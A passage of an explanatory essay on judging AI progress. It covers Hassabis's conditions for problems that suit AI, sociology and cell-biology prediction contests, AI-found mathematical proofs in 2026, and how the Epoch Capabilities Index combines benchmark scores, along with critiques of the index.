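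### Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem

In his 2024 Nobel lecture and other talks, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that AI suits problems with a vast number of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator that can supply more.

Protein structure prediction fits these criteria well. A protein chain can take an astronomical number of shapes, the objective is clearly defined as matching the experimental structure, and the PDB provided examples to learn from. Image recognition also had a clear score and over a million labelled photographs, but it fits less neatly because a program only has to choose among 1,000 labels.

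The conditions don't show when a breakthrough will come. Protein prediction arguably met them for years while CASP scores did not improve. The conditions also came from someone looking back on his own successes, so they are worth checking against a failure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an example from sociology. In 2017 the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades. The organisers kept the answers hidden and scored the 160 submissions on a scale where 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had lost a job.

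The challenge had an objective but not enough of the right data. Its dataset had three times as many features as families. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found influences that the survey had missed, including one child's strong network of support outside her immediate family. A good contest could not make up for these gaps in the data. If AI's famous successes come mostly from problems that meet Hassabis's conditions, they are weak evidence about other problems.

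### Language models in 2018

In July 2018 the researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in an essay that language processing's "ImageNet moment" had arrived. He was referring to how vision researchers used ImageNet, not to a contest win. They routinely trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it to another task, as R-CNN's creators had done. Ruder argued that researchers could now do the same with language by first training a network to predict words in ordinary text.

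This was a claim about a method, and he supported it with gains on several different language tasks, which is the right kind of evidence for such a claim. The problem also met Hassabis's conditions. The number of possible sentences is vast, predicting a word is a clear objective, and the web holds an enormous amount of text that needs no labeling.

Ruder was right. A few months later, Google used this approach to train BERT, which set records on GLUE, and today's large language models also start by learning to predict text. His forecast held up better than Microsoft's claim about SuperGLUE, although Microsoft had a more impressive score as evidence.

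### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory in California, launched its Virtual Cell Challenge, modeled on CASP. Entrants had to predict how reducing the activity of one gene in a human stem cell changes the activity of thousands of others. A program that did this well could save laboratories many experiments.

The number of possible experiments is vast and the data are growing quickly, but the objective was hard to define. A predicted protein structure can be compared with the real one, whereas a prediction about a cell is a long list of gene activities, most of which barely change, and biologists don't agree on which errors matter most. The organisers averaged three measures: how well a program identified the genes that changed, how well it told the effects of different genes apart, and the average size of its errors.

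Entrants found that they could improve their scores by rescaling their predictions, even if this made the predicted activities less realistic. The error measure should have penalised this, but the rules counted any result worse than a simple baseline as zero, so rescaling could not further lower the score of a team that had already accepted a zero on that measure.

A high score therefore didn't show that a program predicted cells well, and the ranking partly reflected who best understood the scoring. The contest revealed this weakness quickly, and the organisers can fix the scoring rule. But until biologists trust the measure as protein researchers trusted GDT_TS, even a win by a huge margin won't have the effect that AlphaFold2's did.

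### Proofs without a benchmark

In 2026 some of AI's most important results came outside any contest. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

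These results are excellent evidence that AI did the task in question. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because nobody had them. Target T1100 was a strong test for the same reason. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions that the program Lean can check automatically. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

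Mathematics is close to Hassabis's description because there are endless possible proofs, a proof is either valid or not, and a program like Lean can give a model as much feedback as it needs. So the speed of progress in mathematics may not carry over to fields where checking an answer takes years.

The results also support a claim about the method, because they cover several branches of mathematics. Unlike benchmark results, however, these announcements don't show how many open problems the models tried and failed to solve. Ordinary tests can no longer provide much information about failures either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

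### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Zachary Lipton, another researcher Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, said that hundreds of models used to be tested on one benchmark, but by 2023 researchers were testing each new model on hundreds of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines such results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, but Epoch controls it.

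An average of the scores wouldn't work, because few models take all the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose one model took tests A and B, and a newer one took B and C. Their results on B show which model is stronger, and this helps to place A and C on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

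expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, or ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch's program estimates all three quantities together from the known results, then converts them to an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

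WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope. The last two columns below apply the formula to recent ECI values:

| Benchmark | Slope | ECI 140 | ECI 150 | ECI 169 | ECI 174 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

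Two models that score 169 and 174 on the index would get nearly the same score on ARC-AGI. The index can still separate them because it includes harder tests, so it can track progress for longer than any one benchmark.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied the new record. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, a five-point gain takes about four months.

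*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. The index is a better basis for this than the two earlier results available for AlexNet. It is also better evidence about AI as a whole than a single win, because a model can't get a high ECI through one lucky or specialised result. If ability at mathematics, programming and puzzles varied independently, one number per model would predict the scores badly.

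### What the index cannot show

A single score still doesn't show how models differ across subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics tests alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to capture such differences by giving each model four ability scores instead of one. It also calls putting people and AI models on a single scale "arguably quite objectionable", because some tests are easy for people and hard for models.

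(Astra's overall figure had risen from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in, so small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight.)

The distance between two scores is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. In the formula, equal steps in ECI multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, but those steps may not be equally useful. According to the same critique, the faster rise since 2024 could be partly an artefact, because developers build models with the benchmarks in mind and researchers write new benchmarks in response to the models.

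Raji and colleagues would add that 41 tests are still a finite collection, since they wrote that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". Evidence from outside the index is therefore especially useful, and it points to real but uneven progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an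 employee.

The index also misses specialised systems. To get an ECI, a model needs scores between 10 and 90 per cent on at least four of the benchmarks. AlphaFold2 can only predict protein structures, so it could never have qualified.
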